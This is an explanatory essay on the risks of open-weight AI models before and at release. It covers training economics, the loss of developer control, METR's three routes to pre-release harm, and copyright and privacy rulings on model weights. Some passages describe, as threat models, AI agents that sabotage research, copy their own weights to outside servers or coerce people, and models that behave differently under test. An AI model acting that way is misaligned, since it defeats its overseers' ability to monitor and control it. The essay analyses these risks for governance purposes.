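# Risks from open-weight AI models before deployment

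## Training, weights, release and use

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight AI model, such as one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking its developer. The weights of a closed model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, stay on machines that the developer or a hosting company controls, and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API). Calling a model "open-weight" claims less than calling it "open-source", because most developers who publish weights don't publish their training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with its data recipe.

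A model can cause or enable harm during the development stage, before its developer intends outsiders to use it. This stage runs from the first plans to the first release, and choices made during it determine much of what outsiders can later do with published weights.

### How training produces weights

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. It does this through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers in these calculations that training can adjust. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights under a 2023 executive order, describes weights as the numerical values that determine which output a model produces for a given input.

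The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. Pre-training improves them by repeating one small step many times. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and a program measures the error against the actual token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which continues text fluently and can reproduce a great deal of technical knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse them.

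Later training, called post-training, continues to change the same weights. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program or a human rater rewards the better attempts. Most training to refuse harmful requests happens at this stage. Models also gain much of their ability during post-training, sometimes very late. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for three extra weeks before publishing the weights, and that its scores for coding and cyber defence rose. Tests run before those three weeks would have measured a weaker model than the one the public received.

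During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure wipes out hours of work rather than weeks. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that someone could run. A developer partway through a long training run therefore has a series of increasingly capable models, some of which have had no safety training.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of examples that is tiny compared with its original training data. The developer can do it, and so can anyone else with the weights.

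### Why a costly model is cheap to copy

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. The six stands for two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and *N* counts only that fraction.

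If *N* is 100 billion and *D* is 10 trillion, both illustrative round numbers, then *C* is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is close to the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model of January 2026. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40 per cent of its peak, an assumption), the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 1,700 chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate price of $25,000 per chip, which puts the total at about $43 million. The developer needs this much hardware to train the model but can reuse the chips afterwards, so the total is not the cost of one model. It also leaves out servers, electricity, staff, data and failed experiments.

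Training produces a file whose size is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's flagship model of autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. The file is 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The smaller version fits on a portable drive and takes a little over three hours to download at one gigabit a second.

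Altering the copy takes little computation for the same reason. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens takes a millionth of the computation of its pre-training, about four chip-hours by the same formula. Real jobs are less efficient because the weights alone fill the memory of many chips, but even a very inefficient job would take far less computation than pre-training. Solaiman and colleagues also list methods that change fewer numbers. One of them, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, 268 million in all, a rank-16 correction consists of two thin tables with about 524,000 numbers between them, or 0.2 per cent as many.

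The recipient's main expense is running the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, cost $200,000 or more. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more accelerator chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Recipients can avoid the purchase price by renting such hardware by the hour, but the largest models still cannot run on ordinary computers.

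### One model from plan to download

Kimi K3.1 Pro makes a convenient case to follow, because its weights became public only after a short spell as a hosted service.

**Planning.** No new weights exist yet, and the developer controls the model's size, its training data and whether to publish it at all. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro to limit malicious use, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such choices have lasting effects because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Moonshot did, however, start from existing weights, building K3.1 Pro by further training K3, itself an open-weight model.

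**Training.** Moonshot and any data-centre supplier it uses hold the weights and every checkpoint. Moonshot can stop the run, delete a checkpoint, retrain on different data or reduce the number of employees with access.

**Testing.** The weights normally stay where they are while staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, try the model out. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the problems on xdev-bench-hard, an internal Moonshot cybersecurity test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions. If Moonshot ran that comparison as described, it held at least for a time a model more capable at cyber tasks than the one it published. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, brought outsiders in earlier with its GLM-5.3. By the account of Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested that model in controlled settings first, wider access followed, and the weights came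 last. (Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the developer's description of its own conduct.)

**Internal use.** Developers also use unreleased models for their own coding and research, often through automated agents. As more people and programs use a model, accidents and theft of the weights become more likely. But the developer can still log the model's activity, restrict its permissions or switch it off.

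**Hosted access.** On 23 October 2026 Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers through its API. For the next twelve days it was in practice a closed model, because customers could use it but only Moonshot and its hosts had the weights. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are still closed in this way. The developer of a closed model can act against accounts that misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported them.

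**Release.** On 4 November Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Everyone who downloaded them then held a copy. Moonshot kept control of its own hosted service and its plans for the next version. Its licence requires companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Licence terms give a developer little control, and NTIA notes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

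**Deployment.** For a closed model, release and deployment nearly coincide, and the developer or its host runs the model. Deploying an open-weight model is a separate step that others can take after its release. A hospital, a hobbyist or a criminal gang can deploy K3.1 Pro on its own or rented machines without Moonshot knowing.

The losses of control that Tse and colleagues and NTIA describe come down to these:

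| What the developer may want to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | Logs cover every request, though not always the purpose behind it | Only on the developer's own hosted service |
| Shut out a user | Close the account | Impossible once the user has a copy |
| Screen prompts and answers | On every request | Only where the deployer chooses to run a filter |
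| Correct a flaw | Replace the model for everybody | Publish a new version and hope people adopt it |
| Stop others altering the weights | Yes, apart from any fine-tuning service on offer | No, and that includes the training to refuse |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Take down the official download; copies remain |

Mistral has warned its customers that the safeguards on its API do not automatically carry over when someone else hosts Large 4, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT.

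### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Consider a drum of flammable solvent in a locked shed. The solvent is a hazard, a source of possible damage. If it leaks while somebody is working nearby, there is exposure, contact with that source. A burn is the harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and in the simplest case it is a product:

expected harm = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure) × size of the harm

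Suppose exposure to a solvent has a 1 per cent chance in a given year, one exposure in five injures someone, and an injury costs $500,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $1,000 a year. A better lock lowers the chance of exposure, and protective clothing lowers the chance that exposure causes injury. Replacing the solvent with water removes the hazard.

Weights that can help someone write working attack code are a hazard, meaning they could lead to harm. Exposure begins when someone who wants to attack, say, a hospital's computers can use the weights. The harm would be the hospital losing its records for a week. Calling a capable checkpoint harmful when it is only stored on a disk confuses hazard with harm, and the difference matters for deciding what to do about the checkpoint.

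Publishing a model's weights greatly increases exposure, because many more people can use the model, but leaves the weights themselves unchanged. If each person with access has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident among *n* people is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. That gives 0.05 per cent for 50 employees and 39 per cent for 50,000 downloaders. These numbers are invented, and real downloaders are neither independent nor alike. Account checks, monitoring and bans limit exposure, but the developer of an open-weight model gives them up at release. It can reduce the hazard from the model itself only before then.

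### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, build most of the leading open-weight models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis that the research firm RedMonk published in September 2026, names only a few exceptions to Chinese dominance at the top, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Two later releases reduce that dominance somewhat. Mistral published Large 4, with a trillion weights, at the end of October, and Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, on 1 December (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). Both are much smaller than K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max (2.4 trillion). TechCentral.ie reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

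The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on how it is measured. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, based on a different index. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights were released, and Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, these lags had grown to 93 and 177 days, because a lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. A measurement taken just after a major open release therefore understates the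 usual lag.

The headline figures may be too small for some purposes. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, Barry compared cyber skills alone and found a longer gap of six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was the best open model in that comparison, and K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet out. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that poor third-party hosting of the open models may have inflated the gap on the private benchmarks. Most people also cannot run the strongest open models. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

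If the recent pattern holds, an ability that appears in a closed product today will probably be available in a downloadable model within two to seven months. Such comparisons measure the lag from the date the closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models trail the best models in development by longer than these comparisons show.

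## What makes a harm one of development

A harm can be classified by the date of the damage, its cause, or the last decision that could have prevented it, and this choice can determine whether it counts as a harm of development. Suppose a thief copies an unreleased model from its developer's servers in March and uses it in June to lock a hospital out of its patient records. The damage comes months after the training run and the thief has no connection to the developer, but the developer never meant anyone outside the company to have the model.

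### Three tests

The simplest way to classify a harm as one of development is by when it occurs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered risks from existing frameworks and coded most of them by whether they occur before or after deployment. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks that could be coded, 62 per cent fell after deployment and 13 per cent before it, while the rest spanned both or had no stated time. These percentages reflect what researchers have written about, not how often or how badly people get hurt.

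A timing test works poorly for the hospital case. The attack comes after training, but the developer never deployed the model, so neither label fits. Internal use is similarly hard to classify. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call it "internal deployment" because the system is already doing real work inside the company. By their usage, an accident among the developer's own staff can happen after deployment even though no outsider has had access. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories are a simplification, since developers release, monitor and retrain models in repeating cycles.

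A cause test classifies a harm by where it came from. *Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, assigns gaps in training data to development, a poor fit between a model's answers and local conditions to deployment, and malicious use to a separate "usage" stage. This helps an engineer decide which part to repair. But most harms have several causes. The hospital attack needed a training run, a weak lock, a thief and probably an unpatched server. Treating the training run as the deciding cause would make nearly every harm from an AI model one of development, while treating the thief as the deciding cause would exclude all misuse, even misuse of a published model that only its developer could have withheld. Slattery and colleagues had this problem when they coded risks by who or what caused them, and 21 per cent ended up in a category for shared or unclear causes.

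The remaining test is to find the last decision that could have prevented the harm. The decision must belong to someone who had legitimate control of the model, did not want the harm and could have foreseen it. Otherwise, the thief's own decision to steal would count. A harm is one of development if the last such decision came before the model's release or was the decision to release it. A decision could have prevented the harm if deciding differently would have made the harm much less likely.

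This working definition is a choice, and none of the taxonomies above uses it. Its advantage is that it separates cases that the timing and cause tests treat as the same. For example, a fraudster might use a model to write convincing scam messages. If the model is closed, the developer can still close the fraudster's account, so the last chance to prevent the harm comes after release. If the fraudster downloaded the weights, that chance passed when the developer published them. Even if the victims lose the same amount at the same time through the same kind of scam, this difference is central to deciding whether to publish a model.

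The definition has drawbacks. It depends on judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and people will disagree about what a developer could have foreseen. It also doesn't determine who is to blame. The thief who attacks a hospital remains responsible for the attack even if the developer had the last good chance to stop it.

### Four kinds of harm

Asking who runs the model when the harm occurs separates the harms that meet the definition into four kinds.

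| Kind | Who runs the model | Last decision that could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done by training | Nobody needs to | What data to gather, and whether and how to train |
| Harm done by the model before release | The developer's staff or automated agents | What the model may do, and who may use it |
| Risk from stored weights | Someone who obtained a copy without permission | Whether to keep the weights, and how to guard them |
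| Later misuse that a planned open release makes foreseeable | Someone who downloaded the published weights | Whether to publish, and in what form |

The table leaves out two common situations. One is customers misusing a closed model, since the developer can still step in. The other is an accident at a hospital that deployed an open-weight model carelessly, since the hospital had its own chance to prevent it.

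The table lists stored weights as a risk because they do no harm until somebody uses them. A single incident can also shift from one kind to another. An employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack causes harm before release, whereas one who smuggles the weights out turns the risk from storage into a theft. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would do both. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious insiders and misbehaving models as parallel threats for this reason. Either could sabotage the developer's research, misuse the model directly or leak the weights.

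### Four awkward cases

The hospital attack followed the theft of stored weights, and the last-decision test classes it as a harm of development. The definition is weakest for models released with closed weights. Suppose the developer had opened the model to paying customers in April, kept the weights closed, and lost them to the thief in May. The theft and the attack would be the same, but the last chance to prevent them would fall after release, so the harm would no longer count as one of development. Any definition that ends at release will have this problem. It doesn't arise for open-weight models, because their weights are already public after release and can't be stolen.

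Publishing a model is the last decision its developer makes about the published copies. If nobody runs them, there is no harm to classify. If someone finds a copy in three years and uses it to write attack code, the harm counts as a result of the decision to publish, provided the developer could have foreseen that use.

Research-only models are harder to classify. A developer might send weights to 200 university groups on condition that they keep them private, and one group's copy might then turn up on a file-sharing site. (The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites Meta's LLaMA as an example of an unintended release.) If sending out the weights counts as release, the careless group had the last chance to prevent the leak, and the harm falls outside the definition. It seems better to treat the groups as custodians, much like a data-centre company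 that stores the weights for the developer. The model is then still unreleased, and the leak is a failure of storage. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of custodians. If each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking its copy, the chance that at least one of the 200 leaks is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A developer that shares weights this widely has come close to publishing them, whatever the terms of its licence.

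Finally, suppose a university runs a published model as an automated agent in an experiment, and the agent deletes files on another company's server. Even though this was an experiment, the harm is one of deployment, because the university controlled the model, did not want the damage and could have disconnected it from the network. The same accident in the developer's own laboratory a month earlier would have been a harm of development.

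### METR's three routes to harm

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes the case for acting before release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The post criticises the weight that developers and testers, including METR, had put on tests before a public launch. It argues that oversight has to begin earlier because holding a powerful model, or using it internally, endangers people outside the company, and tests tied to public launch come too late to deal with that danger.

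METR describes three ways an unreleased model could harm the public. Someone may steal the weights, or the trade secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying their weights to outside hardware, or persuading or coercing people to help them. METR thinks this last kind of behaviour could begin during training.

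Theft belongs with the risk from stored weights, and the other two routes lead to harm done by the model before release. The argument does not cover damage from training itself or misuse after a planned release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites the METR post for the three routes, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the same three. This later work suggests that the post has been influential, but it adds no independent evidence that the premise is true.

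### Does holding a model endanger anyone?

One objection is that a stored file harms nobody. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many later points at which to intervene. They had already argued in the newsletter's *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things.

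This is right about harm, but METR's premise concerns risk. If a thief has a 2 per cent chance of taking it in a given year, a successful thief has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and the incident costs $1 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $2 million a year. These figures are invented. With perfect security, the first factor would be zero and so would the loss. (METR adds that stopping a training run does not remove this risk while the weights exist.)

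Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "deploy". A thief who runs a stolen model is using it, and so is a developer whose AI agents write its code. If such use counts as deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is compatible with METR's. If only a public launch counts, their claim is false for theft and internal misuse. There are also fewer later chances to stop attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without the slow organisational changes that delay ordinary uses of AI. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a published reply, argues only that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system around it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on measures applied to the model.

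Under the last-decision test, harm from stolen weights counts as a harm of development whether the fault lies in training or in poor security, because security is itself part of the development stage. The view that poor security is to blame, not training, has some support, since METR calls possession of the weights dangerous "absent strong security". But a theft requires both a model worth stealing and a way in, and the developer decides on both. If it can't yet protect a model of a certain strength, it can improve its security or wait before training the model. METR recommends securing existing weights before building anything more powerful.

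Delaney and colleagues raise a subtler doubt in a footnote, where they say that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a publicly deployed one, and may be harder. Theft is therefore a risk throughout a closed model's life, and the period before release only adds to it, by an amount that depends on how long the period lasts. If the chance of theft were a steady 1 per cent a month (again an invented figure), it would be 1.4 per cent over six weeks in storage and 5.9 per cent over six months.

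Theft before release matters less for an open-weight model only if the developer publishes the same model it was storing, because the thief then gets early what everyone will get soon. Moonshot's reported comparison between the published Kimi K3.1 Pro and a more capable unrestricted version suggests that the published model may be different. A thief could also take a checkpoint that has had no safety training, or a model that the developer later decides is too dangerous to publish.

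The objection that the size of the risk is unproven is stronger than either of these. METR gives no probability for any of its three routes. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), which made a similar argument two years earlier, expressly left aside how likely an escape was and how much harm it might do. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that restrictions need a stronger justification when they are based on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, especially where less restrictive remedies exist. Even recorded thefts and accidents would show only that a route is possible, not how likely the next model is to follow it.

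METR's defenders can answer that waiting for proof is a poor plan when nobody outside is in a position to collect it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model on public sale produces user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas internal use produces no such signals unless the company chooses to disclose them. A shortage of reported harm is therefore weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, and the sensible response depends on what a precaution costs. Suppose a measure costs *c* and cuts the yearly chance of a harm of size *L* by a fraction *r*. It pays for itself when that chance is greater than

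*c* ÷ (*r* × *L*)

A $5 million security programme that halves the chance of a $1 billion incident is worth buying if that chance exceeds 1 per cent a year. For a $10 billion incident, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. The stored file in the earlier example has a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent, so it would justify the programme if the damage were $10 billion but not if it were $1 billion. An unproven risk can therefore justify better security and some reporting. A ban on training would need a much stronger case, which METR's post doesn't provide.

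### Why tests at launch may come too late

METR's second premise rests on a comparison with ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for parts that a child could choke on, and drug companies run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. Korzekwa calls the equivalent for AI the "product safety model", in which a company builds the system, evaluates it, and either deploys it or sends it back for more work. In his example, a faulty brake line matters little to the public until the car is on public roads.

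An unreleased AI model can endanger people who will never be its customers. A thief who copies its weights can make many more copies, unlike one who steals a prototype car. Brake manufacturers also know roughly what road conditions their product will face. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how traditional safety engineers judge a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on general-purpose models looks instead at what the model can do across all contexts. A developer that publishes weights has little alternative, because it won't learn most of the contexts in which the model is used.

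The comparison is less clear-cut than METR makes it, however, because some ordinary regulation begins before a product is sold. Drug companies have to submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note, and nuclear plants have inspectors on site. A clinical trial already exposes people to the drug, so the regulator doesn't wait for the sale. METR itself cites pathogen research and nuclear technology as better precedents. The complaint should therefore be that AI policy has copied the approach used for cars and toys. Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps they find in AI rules to this approach. The rules are based on the assumptions that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

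Tests before launch are also useful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the world, and a test just before deployment can find problems ahead of that increase. METR grants in a footnote that such tests can prevent many harms, including criminal abuse of a model's API, and calls them necessary but insufficient. The premise is true of the three routes but should not be extended beyond them. For an open-weight model, a test before publication is the last one that can prevent later misuse.

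For theft and internal misuse, how late testing comes depends on the developer. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Much of that time goes on safety testing, so a developer that tests on the first day and acts on the results avoids part of METR's criticism, but not all of it, because testing a model requires running it. Shevlane and colleagues propose looking for warning signs in weaker models before a large training run, then repeating the evaluations at intervals during training.

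Korzekwa argues that a model's behaviour during testing is an unreliable guide to what it will do later. He cites an experiment with simulated organisms in which the researcher tried to remove every mutation that sped up reproduction. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing only while they were in it. If an AI model can do something comparable, testing it earlier is no more informative than testing it later. That possibility is a reason to guard the weights and monitor internal use, which help even when the test results are wrong.

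### What earlier oversight would have to mean

METR asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast the abilities of future models, secure their weights, monitor what staff and agents do, and disclose their policies, with protection for whistleblowers. Others would intervene earlier. Shevlane and colleagues say the first line of defence is not to train a model whose abilities and behaviour pose extreme risk. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to require safety guarantees before work on other systems begins. METR's premises support its own list fairly well, but the more demanding proposals need an estimate of the risk, which METR's argument lacks.

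Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI companies fall on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks through measures such as finding and fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether attackers use a published model, steal one or build their own, which is an advantage over any control at a single company. But the argument about toolmakers is weaker before release, because a developer whose own agents break into someone's computers is also the one running the tool. Better defenses at hospitals would also do little to reveal sabotage inside an AI company.

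One way of acting earlier, delaying public release, could also make matters worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that holding back a release while development and internal use continue at full speed widens the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. The post is tentative and accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It focuses mainly on AI takeover and the concentration of power, but delay can also make theft more likely, because a developer that postpones publication by six months without improving its security gives thieves six more months to try.

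## Harms already done when training ends

Some harms are done before anybody uses the model. Developers collect so much text and so many images that they may copy songs without a licence, private details about people who never consented, and even photographs of child abuse. Contractors, often in low-wage countries, label examples for training. Some of them read or look at violent or sexual material for a living so that developers can teach the model to refuse requests for it. People who live near a data centre may have to put up with noise and extra demand on the local water supply and power grid.

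The electricity used in training is easy to estimate. The example model described earlier took 4.2 million chip-hours to train, and an H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Assuming cooling and other equipment add 50%, the run uses about 4.4 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 420 American homes use in a year. Publishing the weights doesn't change that figure, but it could save electricity elsewhere if other developers build on the model instead of training their own.

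Publication matters more if the weights themselves are unlawful, because each download may repeat the violation. Versions of this argument exist in copyright, data protection and criminal law.

### Do weights contain the works they learned from?

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken" (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled mostly for GEMA. The judges found two separate acts of copying, one when the model delivered the lyrics to a user and one in the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

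A language model's weights can contain a song's lyrics, even though nobody can point to where in the weights they are stored. The chance that a model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If it gives every token of a 300-token lyric a probability of 0.999, the chance that it reproduces the full text is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. At 0.3 per token, a plausible figure for text it has never seen, the chance is about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. These values are illustrative, but Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities for memorised content were often close to 100 per cent. A model that reproduces a full lyric is therefore very unlikely to have done so by chance.

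OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. According to Meese, the court accepted that the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not the training itself. Mondaq's summary says the court reasoned that lyrics that remain in the finished model no longer serve any analysis. The judges also rejected OpenAI's argument that users alone were responsible for ChatGPT's output.

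Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted an injunction, damages and a right to information, but dismissed a claim about lyrics that the chatbot had altered and wrongly attributed. OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal was still pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

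A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped much of its case before judgment. It gave up the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it dropped a claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

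The remaining copyright claim concerned the weights. UK law forbids people to import or deal in what they know or have reason to believe is an "infringing copy" of a work. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy wherever Stability had made them, because making them in the UK would have been an infringement. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article". But she held that weights which had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy, and called them ["purely the product of the patterns and features"](IRIS Merlin) learned in training.

 

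Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed an appeal in that case, too, as pending in May 2026.

Much of the sharp contrast that Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* draws between the rulings comes from differences in the evidence. The Munich judges had seen the lyrics come out of the model, whereas nobody in London claimed that the photographs were in the weights. An English judge who found that a model stored particular works could probably treat it as an infringing copy without contradicting Smith. The Munich finding about copies inside the model is little help to an author whose work influenced the weights but can't be recovered from them. Deciding whether weights contain copies therefore requires testing the model for each work.

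If the Munich court's reasoning stands, each download of a model that has memorised a song would arguably be another copy of the song. The court didn't need to decide this because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are closed. OpenAI can filter its own service or replace the model, much as Stability blocked prompts. But an order against the developer of an open-weight model doesn't bind the people who have downloaded its weights, so GEMA would have to find and sue them one at a time.

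### When weights count as personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a model's weights if the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In its summary of Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and it leaves the authorities to judge each case.

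A model passes the Board's test if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would bring out such data, even by accident. The authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Anonymity is harder to show for published weights because people can query them without a provider's limits or monitoring. Suppose one query in a million extracts a real person's private details. If a hosted service cuts off suspicious users after 10,000 queries, each has about a 1 per cent chance of success. Someone with the weights can run 10 million queries and should expect about ten successes. These numbers are invented, but the same weights could plausibly pass a test of anonymity behind an API and fail it once anyone can download them.

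The Board also considered what happens if the developer broke the law in training. Velli (2024) sets out its three scenarios, which depend on who uses the model and whether personal data remain in it:

- If the same company trains and deploys a model that retains personal data, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach taints later use.
- If another organisation deploys it, that organisation should have made an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.
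- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make its later operation unlawful, though the authority can still punish the breach.

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model containing personal data falls under the second scenario. The hospital will find its check difficult because it will seldom have access to the training data.

Authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, which in a serious case may mean erasing the model. Velli notes that deleting data can be technically complex once a system has learned from it. The dependable method is to retrain without the data, which would cost about $8.4 million for the example model at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Deleting the weights and retraining largely solves the problem for a closed developer, but it doesn't change copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

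### Models built to make child abuse images

The UK has gone further and made some models illegal to own, at least on paper. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program or information in electronic form, so a file of weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People who possess or supply such a model have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. People who make one do not have this defence.

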